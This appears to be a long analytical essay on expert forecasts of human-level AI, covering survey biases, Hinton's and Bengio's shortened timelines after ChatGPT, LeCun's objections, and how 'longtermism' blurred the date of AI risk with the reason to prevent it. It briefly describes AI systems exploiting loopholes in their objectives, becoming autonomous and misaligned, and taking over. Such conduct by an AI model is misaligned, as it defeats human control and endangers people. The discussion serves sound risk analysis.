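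The low response rate proves little by itself. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but very large mailings could expect about 10%. AI Impacts also tried to avoid attracting mainly people worried about risk. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The best evidence against this bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or something similar was also 5%, so people already worried about AI risk cannot have produced the headline figure.

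But that check was about extinction, so it does not rule out a bias in the forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Researchers who think HLMI is centuries away have less reason to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire about it.

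Other gaps in the sample may instead have made the published date too late. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If they expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the published date is too late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 report, found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

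None of this weakens the evidence for the trend much, because a bias present in both 2022 and 2023 would shift both dates without producing a thirteen-year fall between them.

### How near was "near-term"?

Amateur forecasters reacted earlier than the researchers. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, opened two questions about AGI in 2020. One concerns a "weakly general" system, which must pass a few tests, including school mathematics and a video game. The other concerns the "first general AI system" and is harder, since the system must also be able to assemble a model car. The medians for both fell steeply in the spring of 2022, after a run of impressive new models, whereas the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer gave almost the same date as in 2016. The volunteers' dates were also much earlier than the researchers', partly because even the harder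 Metaculus question sets a lower bar than HLMI. The volunteers also chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample.

Researchers' timelines in 2023 looked short or long depending on which question they answered. Adamczewski gives the raw responses from those who estimated the chance of arrival within a set number of years. The median chance of machines that could do every task within twenty years was 30%, and about 85% of respondents gave at least 4%. For machines that could do every occupation, the median within twenty years was 2%. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, when a person aged 30 in 2023 would be 54 and 123 respectively.

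An advocate could fairly cite the first set of answers to argue that the danger might arrive soon. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, only four years away. For a risk of this size, a 10% chance is enough to justify acting, by the same reasoning Russell and colleagues had used when they compared safety research to insuring a house. But the advocate could not fairly say in 2023 that AI researchers as a body expected such machines soon, because even on the more favourable question their 50% date was 24 years off. The label "near-term" suited Kokotajlo's forecast, which had a median of about 2030, but it suited the views of the typical researcher who published at the field's main conferences much less well.

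## Why did senior researchers shorten their estimates in 2023?

Two researchers who openly changed their minds in 2023 were much better known to the public than the people who answered those surveys. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In the first half of 2023, Hinton and Bengio cut their estimates for human-level AI from several decades to between 5 and 20 years, and began to warn that it could wipe out humanity. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had seen the same systems but thought the warnings were ridiculous.

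### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. People who had followed GPT-3 had already seen a program write fluent paragraphs on request, but GPT-3 worked best when the user knew how to write a prompt with examples. Anyone could type a question into ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its release, according to the New Statesman.

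In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and took the ones he found as a sign that it was still far from being able to reason. Within a month or two, he decided that the best systems had largely mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test", in which a judge tries to tell whether a hidden partner in a text conversation is a person or a machine. He had not expected that for decades. GPT-4 then did noticeably better at what he calls "system 2" tasks, which take deliberate reasoning instead of intuition.

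Bengio had spent years looking for new methods that would give neural networks this ability. He then saw for himself that it had improved in GPT-4, which he believed differed from earlier models mainly in computing power and data. This was partly a guess, because OpenAI had disclosed very little about how it built the model. If he was right, a company could try for further advances simply by spending more, as Gwern had argued in 2020.

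Other specialists were just as surprised. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman that for most of his 17-year career, progress had seemed so slow that talking about human-level AI hardly made sense.

### The new estimates

Hinton and Bengio each gave several versions of their estimates. Hinton gave his first in a March interview with CBS, quoted in the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports the range he gave in May, when he left Google, and Musto, writing for Fox News, reports what he told NPR. Bengio gave his in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June, in his July testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), and in the August essay.

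| Who and where | What would arrive | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, CBS | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less |
| Hinton, May interviews | AI smarter than people | Up to 50 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Hinton, NPR | AGI | 30 to 50 years | Perhaps only 5 years |
| Bengio, FAQ | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence |
| Bengio, Senate | Human-level AI | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades |
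| Bengio, August essay | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |

Hinton was open about his uncertainty. In March he told CBS that the dangers were worth worrying about but would not arrive "in the next year or two", according to News on 6's *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI*. In another interview, carried by Technology Times, he expected the crunch in 5 to 20 years but would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred.

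Bengio's figures are more precise, perhaps too precise. He gave a 95% interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. If he split the remaining 5% evenly, he saw only a 2.5% chance that it would take longer than twenty years. Yet in the same FAQ he accepted that important pieces were missing and that, with luck, finding them might take many more decades. The typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey that autumn gave a 30% chance that within twenty years machines would be able to do every task. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap between the two estimates.

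The interval also implies at most a 5% chance of arrival within five years. In the Senate, Bengio called arrival that soon "particularly worrisome" because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to prepare. But a senator who read that human-level AI could come "possibly within the next few years" would not have guessed that Bengio had recently put the chance of superhuman AI by then so low.

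Bengio's FAQ also shows how a change of date alone can change an estimate of danger. He invited experts to judge four statements, assuming no new regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
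- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose a reader gives B, C and D 50% each. With A at 5%, the risk is about 2%. If the reader raises A to 50% because of ChatGPT, the risk becomes about 19%, even though the reader's opinion of how dangerous superhuman AI would be has not changed.

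### Hinton's argument about shared learning

Hinton also gave up his long-held assumption that the way to improve neural networks was to make them more like the brain. He told RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that in early 2023 he was trying to make AI use less energy when he realised that digital computers "might actually be superior to biological intelligence".

His reasoning starts from the fact that a digital network stores everything it has learned as numbers, the strengths of its connections. Engineers can therefore run identical copies on thousands of machines, give each copy different material to study, and combine the resulting changes. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said at a conference described in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. People cannot share knowledge this way. A physicist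 teaching quantum mechanics has to put it into words, and the student has to slowly reconstruct the understanding from them.

Bengio adopted the argument and quantified the difference. He wrote in the August essay that speech carries about 39 bits a second. A network with a trillion connections, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits, which would take about 13,000 years to read aloud at that rate. Computers can exchange that much in minutes or hours. The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since many of those bits are of little use and a sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows the subject, but the advantage is still enormous.

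Hinton was also struck by how much knowledge the models held. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* quotes him as saying that GPT-4 has thousands of times more knowledge than a person in about 2% of the connections. His comparison was an estimate, because OpenAI had not published the model's size. A simpler explanation than a better learning method is that GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person could read. Hinton accepted that the brain has one great advantage, its low energy use. He thought digital intelligence needed too much power ever to have evolved by itself.

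The argument about shared learning is a good reason to expect that AI would not stop at the human level, but it is a much weaker guide to when AI will reach that level. Engineers had been training copies of networks in parallel for years, so the fact behind Hinton's argument was not new. He based his date on his impression of how fast the models had improved. "I always thought AI would catch up with the brain," he told the New Statesman. The speed had surprised him, and it had made the problem "urgent".

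### Why the date mattered to them

Hinton and Bengio had both heard about the danger before. In 2015, Hinton remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but that same year he suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. When the New Statesman asked why that had not been alarming enough, he answered that things due "in my children's lifetime matter much more than things that aren't", and added that this was just how people are.

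Bengio had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI, and followed its argument. But he wrote in the August essay that he had thought the existential risk would become relevant only in the distant future, and he went on with his work. In 2023 he was thinking about his 20-month-old grandson, who would be in his early twenties at the far end of the 5-to-20-year range. Both men had accepted much of the argument for years but acted on it only when they thought people they loved might be among the victims. They did not have to adopt longtermism to change their minds.

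### Why LeCun and others were not persuaded

LeCun thought that people were reading too much into fluent language. In remarks reported by Citi Newsroom, he said that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language, so a system trained on text misses it. An AI could pass the US bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a 10-year-old can learn to do in ten minutes. He concluded that researchers were "missing something really big", and that AI was not yet as intelligent as a dog.

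If conversation is a milestone on the road to general intelligence, reaching it decades early suggests that later milestones will come early too. But success at conversation is weak evidence about those milestones if a machine can learn to converse without learning how the physical world works, and this is a serious objection to the way Bengio changed his estimate. Hinton disputed LeCun's claim that understanding the world requires acting on it, arguing that astrophysicists understand black holes without being able to act on them. His reply counters the strongest form of the claim, but astrophysicists grew up handling ordinary objects, which GPT-4 had never done.

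LeCun was sure that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, but he also disagreed about what would happen then. Speaking to the BBC in June, he called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He believed that designers could give AI an objective that kept it from behaving badly. Verdict quotes him as saying that if a system turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". Bengio told the New Statesman that experience with deep learning suggested otherwise, because it is very hard to write an objective that does exactly what its designer wants, and the system usually finds loopholes.

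It is less clear that LeCun disagreed about the date. Bengio told the Senate that all three Turing Award winners had shortened their estimates and now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He added that he and LeCun both thought AI still lacked something needed for reasoning, while Hinton believed researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients. Verdict reports that LeCun's own estimate that June was years or perhaps even decades, which could fit Bengio's range or a much later date. LeCun and Bengio differed most clearly over whether people could keep such a system under control.

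Andrew Ng, one of the sceptics Baum had quoted, also remained unconvinced. In June 2023 he said that he was struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and asked people who thought it did to explain why. He had already opposed a pause in development, arguing that better models would help in fields such as education and health care and that only heavy-handed government action could enforce a pause. David Barber, who directed the AI centre at University College London, told the New Statesman that he had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but had no "visceral sense" of them, because developers do not give these systems the agency they would need. Bengio replied to this kind of objection in his essay by pointing out that programmers had already built AutoGPT, which cheaply turned a chatbot into a program that pursued goals on the internet.

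### Three public statements

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, and by early May so had more than 27,000 others, according to Brown. The signatories warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. They gave no date for AGI, and based their urgency on the claim that existing systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They did not appeal to future generations, but Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who had criticised large language models for other reasons, replied that longtermism lay behind the letter.

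Hinton did not sign the open letter calling for a pause. He thought a pause was "utterly unrealistic" because China would carry on if the United States stopped. But he agreed about the urgency. In an interview quoted in Fortune (2023), he called the existential risk "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now".

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies.

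The sentence contains no date, probability or moral argument, so a signature on it is not evidence of anyone's timeline. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 and feared for their children could sign it, and so could someone who expected it in 2100 and cared mainly about people not yet born. The wording was close to the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended two years earlier. The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war do suggest a nearer danger, because either could begin this year and governments prepare for both without any theory about the far future.

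*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Hinton, Bengio and 22 others released in October, is the only one of the three to give a date. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, which means by about 2040. They included human extinction among the possible results and asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They also rejected the idea that society must choose between dealing with present harms and preparing for later ones. To show how fast AI was progressing, they compared current systems with GPT-2, the most advanced language model in 2019, which could not reliably count to ten. Bengio (2023) repeated this comparison to senators in December in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*.

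### How much rested on evidence, and how much on authority?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were good evidence that Hinton's and Bengio's earlier estimates had been wrong. In a 2017 talk, Bengio had told his audience to "set aside your fears" because machines were still very far from the abilities of a two-year-old. Someone who has misjudged the pace of a field by decades should become less confident and take nearer dates seriously. That supports Hinton's loose range of a year to a century, but not a 95% interval only fifteen years wide.

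Bengio had another reason that outsiders could not check. He told the Senate that his own research on reasoning led him to believe the field could be close to a breakthrough on the missing pieces. He may have known something others did not, but researchers also tend to be hopeful about their own projects. His views and Hinton's were also not independent, since the two were in touch and Bengio cited Hinton's lectures for the argument about digital hardware.

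Hinton and Bengio's authority made it harder to claim that only people who did not understand AI were worried about it. Hinton left Google partly to speak freely and partly because of his age. Bengio said it was painful to think that his life's work might be destructive. Both would have been more comfortable without these worries, which is good evidence that they were sincere. However, building neural networks does not teach anyone to predict when a technology will arrive, so their expertise did not make them reliable forecasters.

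The researchers' uncertainty was easily lost in press coverage. Romero (2023) complained in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk* that journalists reported Hinton's fear but left out his uncertainty. "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know," Romero wrote. Hinton would probably have agreed, since he said in the University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* that "Nobody really knows what's going to happen." By mid-June, many chief executives feared that AI could destroy humanity within 5 to 10 years, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). Few of them are likely to have worked out that timeline themselves.

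### Hinton and Bengio since 2023

Hinton's later estimates have moved in both directions. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, he gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years. That left a 50% chance that it would take longer than the upper end of his earlier range, though Analytics India Magazine reported the estimate as a shorter timeline. A year later, after companies had built models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, he saw "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", according to PPC Land.

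By mid-2026 Hinton, then 78, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. He also believed that AI would surpass human intelligence in his lifetime, and he expected it to outdo the best mathematicians within a decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered that their developers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings. Marcus was disputing whether the models have inner experience, which has little bearing on Hinton's dates. Hinton had said in 2023 that he worried about what AI could do, whether or not it was conscious.

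Bengio's range has stayed much the same. Futurism reports that he later placed catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. It also reports a journalist's complaint that he passed over the damage already being done by fake videos and by chatbots' effects on mental health. In an interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, Bengio said he wanted his children to have a future and a democracy to live in. He said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

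## How was the date of a risk confused with the moral reason to prevent it?

Bengio feared that AI could kill his grandson within twenty years, but effective altruists classed his new cause under "longtermism", the moral view that protecting the long-term future is a priority. Some people took the word to mean that the catastrophe was far away, and others assumed that anyone who feared the catastrophe must hold that moral view.

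### Four combinations of date and reason

In August 2022, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, distinguished the date of a risk from the moral reason to prevent it. Longtermists mostly care about the lasting effects of events such as an AI takeover, which might be only 10 or 20 years away. He thought the word "longtermism" naturally brings to mind convoluted schemes to change what happens a century from now.

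Confusing the date of a risk with the reason to prevent it makes some longtermists seem to contradict themselves. Lifland's example was a longtermist who says that AGI is coming soon, so people should worry less about the climate in a hundred years. This is consistent if the speaker cares about humanity's whole future and believes that AI could end it by 2040, but it sounds absurd to someone who thinks longtermism means caring about distant events.

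A near or distant event can go with either reason for preventing it, which gives four cases:

| | For the sake of people alive now | For the sake of people not yet born |
|---|---|---|
| **The event comes within about twenty years** | Strengthening a dam that may burst next winter, to save the families below it | Saving a wild relative of wheat that is about to die out, so that farmers centuries from now can breed from it |
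| **The event comes much later** | Keeping a pension fund from running dry in 2075, for workers who are now 20 | Burying nuclear waste so that it does not leak in the year 3000 |

In ordinary speech, "long-term" could describe every case here except the dam.

An AI takeover in 2035 belongs in the top row, but its column depends on why someone wants to prevent it. If the takeover led to extinction, it would kill about eight billion people and prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived after them. Bengio's fear for his grandson belongs in the left column. A strong longtermist's concern belongs in the right column, because strong longtermists think the lost generations are by far the greater loss. Many people hold both reasons. The same takeover can therefore be both a "near-term risk", which describes its date, and a "longtermist cause", which describes someone's reason for preventing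 it. Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions don't include whose lives are the reason for acting.

Replacing "longtermism" with "existential risk" does not remove the ambiguity. As one reader of Alexander's 2022 post pointed out, the threat may be close, but the human potential it endangers lies mostly in the distant future. An AI takeover that left everyone alive, comfortable and permanently powerless would be an existential catastrophe, but it might harm people alive today far less than extinction would. The reader suggested using "imminent risk of human extinction" to mean that everyone may soon die.

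### How funders and surveys built the confusion in

In January 2018, *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing the funder's money into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. The funder would judge grants from "long-termist" buckets by how much they improved the odds of a good long-term outcome for civilisation, and grants from "near-termist" buckets by how much good they did over a shorter period. Karnofsky expected the long-termist buckets to receive at least half of the money.

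Long-termism was defined mainly by an ethical view and near-termism by a date, so a single grant could satisfy both definitions. A long-termist gave substantial moral weight to people who would otherwise never exist, and was comfortable acting on speculation about the far future. For the near-termist view, Open Philanthropy suggested counting the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, which from 2018 meant until about 2068. Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI was about 2050, so preventing a catastrophe at that date would save lives well within the near-termist window.

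Karnofsky wrote that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth funding for its benefits to the current generation alone. But he discussed such work mainly under the long-termist heading, which could also cover efforts with no particular deadline, such as promoting international peace.

In June 2021 the funder renamed its "near-termist" work "Global Health and Wellbeing". Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* that the new name described what the grants were meant to increase, while the old one gave the false impression that future generations were not valued in this work. Alexander Berger, who led the renamed portfolio, said in an interview the following month that the staff had adopted "near-termism" more or less by accident, as a contrast to longtermism. Before that they had said "short-termism", which he called "even more of a slur". He thought "near-termism"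 sounded like a theory about whether future people count, or about whether it is better to help people sooner, and he knew of few people who defended the idea that sooner is better.

People had evidently taken a word about time as a statement about whose lives matter. The new name dealt with that, but AI and biosecurity stayed under "longtermism", a word about values that people could take to mean the risks were far off.

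The differences Karnofsky listed between the two teams were largely about evidence. The health team gave more weight to track records and expected recognisable results within about ten years. The longtermist team worked on problems where evidence was thin, and some of its key premises might not become clear for "decades or more". That timescale is reasonable for AI if AGI is far off, but if AGI arrives in 2035, some of those premises will be tested within fourteen years of the announcement.

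The division also made it easy to overlook how many living people a dollar spent on AI safety might save, a comparison that Lifland attempted in 2022. The longtermist team asked how much a grant raised the chance of a very long-lasting, positive future, while the health team measured benefits in units such as years of healthy life. Neither standard required that calculation.

Surveys of effective altruists used similar categories. For several years the analysts grouped AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear war as "longtermist" causes, and global poverty and mental health as "neartermist" ones. In one *EA Survey*, 47% of the most engaged respondents gave top priority only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a neartermist one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. Under this grouping, someone who prioritized nuclear war only because they feared it would kill their family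 next year would have a longtermist priority. One reader objected that longtermism is a justification for choosing some causes over others, not a set of causes. The analysts answered that they used the words as shorthand, and that the groups might instead reflect different attitudes to evidence. A later edition asked people to divide resources between "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)" and two "Near-term" options, which still contrasted a moral view with a period of time.

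The shorthand had some basis, since respondents who said that effects on the very long-term future mattered most also tended to give AI safety a higher priority. Concern about AI was therefore fair evidence, though not proof, that an effective altruist was a longtermist. It was much weaker evidence about people outside the movement, such as Hinton.

### Advocates who meant "not far off"

In July 2022, an AI safety researcher using the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist published *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. The essay complained that the longtermist label made the field seem abstract and remote, even though AGI would probably arrive within the author's lifetime. It also argued, separately, that a person could give AI safety a high priority without putting much value on future generations.

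A near date helps the second argument, because it means people alive today are in danger. The slogan wrongly suggests that it also makes the cause less attractive to longtermists; "not only longtermist" would have been accurate. In a reply to readers, the author, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, described the work as "overwhelmingly sensible from a longtermist perspective" and explained the point was that it also made sense from other perspectives.

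Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a clearer version of the mistake on Twitter around the time of Lifland's essay. He wrote that the branding of longtermism confused him because most longtermists seemed to think AGI was an existential risk "in the very short term". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, explained that bad AI might kill everyone in 50 years, but on the longtermist view most of the harm would fall on the trillions of people who would then never be born. Altman agreed that this was the argument, but he moved from the date of the risk to the reason for preventing it, asking whether the prospect of everyone dying was not powerful enough on its own.

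### Critics who inferred an ideology

On 31 March, Gebru's research institute published a reply by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors to the open letter calling for a pause (DAIR, 2023). They called the letter's hypothetical risks "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism" and said this ideology ignored the harm that AI systems were already doing.

They had some grounds for the connection. They described the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, as a longtermist body broadly aligned with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. If this is right, it is evidence about the organiser's motives, but much weaker evidence about those of signatories such as Bengio. DAIR expressed dismay at how many computing professionals had signed.

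The press repeated the inference. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* said that some of the letter's supporters and organisers subscribed to longtermism. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* criticised longtermism too, but also argued that ChatGPT was "obviously not a path to superintelligence". The claim about ChatGPT matters more, because if it is true, the letter is much less urgent for everyone, longtermist or not. Refuting longtermism would not reduce the danger to people alive now, such as Bengio's grandson, if that claim is false.

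AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated systems, made a more careful case two and a half years later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously, but object to AGI receiving outsized attention while existing models already need governing. They accept what they call longtermism's "valid moral claim", that future individuals matter, but reject the mathematics that usually comes with it.

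Even so, Loi and colleagues sometimes mix the two meanings. They write that they, like longtermists, believe in considering long-term risks to society from AI. But a civil servant who plans for AI's effect on pensions in 2070 is also considering a long-term risk, without holding any special view about the unborn. Loi and colleagues define longtermism as the idea that the far-future effects of an action should dominate decisions. As an example, they say longtermists would give more weight to changing the probability of extinction than to building a hospital. Yet extinction in 2035 would kill people alive today, including the hospital's patients. Someone who counted only those people could still choose removing a 1% chance of extinction over building the hospital, since 1% of eight billion is 80 million expected deaths. Judged by the example, that person would wrongly count as a longtermist.

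The paper's main example of someone who treats AGI as inevitable is Altman, to whom it attributes the claim that AGI could arrive in 2025. That is a near-term forecast, yet the paper describes the wider dispute as one between "near-term and long-term perspectives".

Loi and colleagues mainly object that longtermists multiply a small probability by a virtually infinite number of future people, after which no present concern can compete. This is a serious objection to strong longtermism, but it has less force against someone who fears for people alive today, because there are only about eight billion of them. Several of their other objections apply to both positions and could be made against Bengio without mentioning longtermism. They object that the probabilities come from polling experts about something that has never happened, and that adding up benefits may be the wrong way to think about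 violations of basic rights. They also suspect that forecasters neglect slower routes to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against a grave threat.

### What the mistake costs

The most obvious harm from this confusion is that people who disagree about the date argue about ethics instead. According to AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, newcomers who met AI risk through longtermism, for example in introductory courses on effective altruism, got caught up in whether future people matter and whether to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Those who were persuaded on both points still had to be convinced that AI was dangerous. This is one person's impression, but the point is sound, because whether future people matter doesn't affect the probability of AGI by 2035. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander likewise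 wanted objections to focus on whether there was really a high chance of everyone dying soon, rather than on whether anyone could predict the effects of their actions in the year 30,000.

People can also argue about dates when they really disagree about values. In his exchange with Altman, Buterin supposed that the worst nuclear war might kill one to two billion people, while extinction would kill eight billion. Extinction is then four to eight times as bad if only the living count, and incomparably worse if future generations count fully. Two funders could therefore agree that AGI will arrive in 2035, and on how dangerous it will be, yet disagree about how much money to move from preventing nuclear war to AI safety because they value future generations differently.

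Asking what a later date would change helps show whether people disagree about when a risk will arrive or about why to prevent it. The date was central for Hinton, who cared most about what would happen in his children's lifetime. A strong longtermist would regard extinction in 2150 as nearly as great a loss as extinction in 2035, and would value the later date mainly for the extra time to prevent it.

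## How did advocates argue that extinction risk is near-term?

In 2022, several writers in and around effective altruism argued that the movement was introducing AI risk in the wrong way. Advocates often began by asking newcomers to care about people thousands of years in the future, when they could have said that AI might kill the newcomers themselves. The argument rests on three claims: AI could cause extinction within the newcomers' lifetimes, the word "longtermist" hides this, and advocates don't need to defend a controversial moral view before asking for help. The first claim depends on forecasts, but researchers can test the second and much of the third, because they concern how people react to a message.

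### The pitch without the philosophy

Neel Nanda had recently joined the AI company Anthropic to work on safety when he published the blog post *Post 45* in February 2022. He thought most of what effective altruists recommended would follow if AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or if pandemics had at least a 0.1% chance. He gave people alive now more weight than distant generations and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but he said this had basically no effect on what he did. He thought introductory courses should leave out the moral philosophy, because each extra premise in a strange argument is another point at which the listener may give up.

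Nanda's case for a 1% chance of extinction began with the human brain. Evolution produced it under tight limits on energy and size, so engineers could plausibly do better, and a more intelligent species might treat people as people treat gorillas, which survive mainly because people want them to. He treated Cotra's forecast as a rough upper bound on the date, which fell well within his lifetime. Even if deep learning proved a fad, AI research was less than 70 years old and its dominant approach had changed every 10 to 30 years, so a different one might succeed in time. He put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but argued only for 1% because he thought that was enough.

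Alexander made the same case in April, and later apologised to Nanda for accidentally repeating it. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he told readers under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they knew. He also pointed out that the label fit the work poorly, since the average biosecurity project that the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund supported was meant to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. He didn't want philosophers to conceal their real motives, but he thought other audiences should hear about the danger first.

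In August the journalist Matthew Yglesias brought the argument to a wider audience in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* He contrasted AI risk with global poverty, effective altruism's original cause. Nobody disputes that Burundi is poorer than Baltimore, so advocates of giving to Burundi have to change people's values. But suppose a charity handing out bed nets discovered a new malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within decades. It would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but could assume they would want to stop it. Yglesias thought AI safety advocates were in the same position as this charity. Their claim that AI might cause extinction within 20 to 40 years was very controversial, but adding that people should try to prevent this did not make it more controversial.

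The analogy suits the moral premise, but it makes the factual premise look easier to establish than it is. Biologists could show the parasite to a sceptic, whereas an advocate of AI safety has to persuade people that a system nobody has built will arrive soon and be deadly. Cotra's median date supports only the claim about timing. For the claim about danger, Yglesias relied on her separate view that, without countermeasures, the companies' research would probably end in an AI takeover, which is why he could describe the risk as highly probable. Other people who used her dates thought the danger was much smaller.

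Readers of Nanda's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it appeared as *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, also pointed out that even a very important problem doesn't give people a reason to change careers unless there is a good plan for reducing it. People in AI safety disagreed about which research helped, and some thought careless work would make things worse. Someone trying to end factory farming could accept everything Nanda said and reply that factory farming was important and neglected too. Nanda conceded that a reasonable person might consider another problem even bigger.

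Yglesias was less troubled by this because he thought the search for a single top priority was "a little bit fake". A columnist could do little about AI risk, since writing about it every week would only bore people, and he already did nearly all he could. His donations to global health did not compete with that work. This fairly describes a journalist's choices, but a student choosing a career or a foundation dividing its budget has to rank causes.

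### Is AI the most likely reason to die young?

In the July 2022 essay on dying young, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, a 23-year-old man in the UK, tried to estimate the danger AI posed to him over the next 30 years. Cotra's 2020 forecast implied about a 47% chance that AGI would arrive in that time. A report by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a 7.9% chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. UK mortality tables put the author's chance of dying of anything else at 5.3%.

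Chance of death from AI = 0.47 × 0.079 ≈ 3.7%

Share of early deaths due to AI = 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) ≈ 41%

The other causes combined are still more likely than AI. But none accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, which here means a risk of about 1.3%, so on these figures AI is the most likely single cause.

The result treats every catastrophe in Carlsmith's estimate as if it killed everyone, but Carlsmith was estimating the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity, which some people might survive. The author also warned that the inputs could be much too high, because hardly anyone outside effective altruism had studied these questions seriously and the people who had were already inclined to worry.

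The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had also written the sceptical post about larger language models, found a mistake in the spreadsheet. It correctly counted ordinary deaths only among people who had survived to each age, but didn't do the same for deaths from AI, so some of the men counted as killed by AI in 2050 had already died of something else. Since only 5.3% of the men die of other causes in the whole period, correcting this removes at most 0.2 percentage points from the 3.7%, and AI's share stays at about 40%.

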